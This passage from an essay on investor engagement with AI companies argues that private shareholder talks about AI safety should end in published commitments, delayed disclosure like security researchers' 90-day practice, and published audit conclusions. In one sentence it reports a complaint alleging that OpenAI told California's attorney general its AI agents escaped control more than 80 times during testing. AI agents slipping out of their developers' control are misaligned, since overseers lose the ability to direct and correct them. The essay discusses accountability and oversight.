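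These are good reasons to keep the conversation private, but few of them justify keeping the result private. A manager can speak frankly about a failed safeguard privately, and the company can still announce later how it will respond. It can also publish a promise to test every model without revealing the test questions.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company might refuse to promise anything if it had to do so publicly. Some useful private promises would probably disappear. But an investor who withdraws a proposal also gives up the public debate that a vote would have produced. If SHARE had withdrawn its proposal at Shopify in return for a vague private assurance, the public would not have seen the board's written reasons or SHARE's reply, and would have had no commitment it could check.

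Who receives confidential information also matters. A government tester may have the expertise to judge a safety claim, and a regulator may have the power to act on it. Most investors have neither, and they have a financial reason to announce a success. They may also be unable to share what they learn. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta could demand information and publish that figure in a lawsuit. An investor who had learned it under a confidentiality agreement probably could not have disclosed it.

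OpenAI's thin answers to the state's subpoenas are a warning for investors too. The company may have been defensive because it expected to be sued, and it might have been franker with a friendly shareholder. But investors have no power to demand the records, so they couldn't tell a frank answer from a merely reassuring one. Confidentiality makes this worse because it hides the answers from employees, customers and researchers who might spot a false one.

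### Private talks with a public result

Investors can keep most of the benefits of private talks if they insist on publishing the outcome. Most simply, both sides could post the original request, the agreed terms and the due date on the day the investor withdraws the proposal. CIBC already prints withdrawn proposals with its replies. Six months later, the company could report what it had done, as Wang and colleagues suggest for public pledges. This would work equally well at Walmart or Shopify, because investors can hold a company to its word whether or not it develops advanced models.

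Some agreements need a delay before their terms are published. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and wait a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing it. An investor and an AI developer could do the same when their agreement concerns a dangerous weakness. They would announce at once that an agreement existed and when they would publish its terms. This would give the company time to fix the problem without letting it keep its promise secret indefinitely.

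Investors could also ask the six signatories of the White House accord to publish the auditor's name, what the auditor was allowed to examine and whether the company passed. The signatories have already agreed to pay for an auditor, so publishing this would cost them little more. Managers might agree even at a company whose founders control the vote.

Investors could ask Microsoft and Amazon for an auditor on at least the same terms as the six signatories, with a published conclusion. If SB 53 covers the company, they could also ask it to put the audit in its safety framework, so that California could sue if the company didn't do the audit. The negotiation could stay private, but anyone could check whether the auditor's conclusion had been published.
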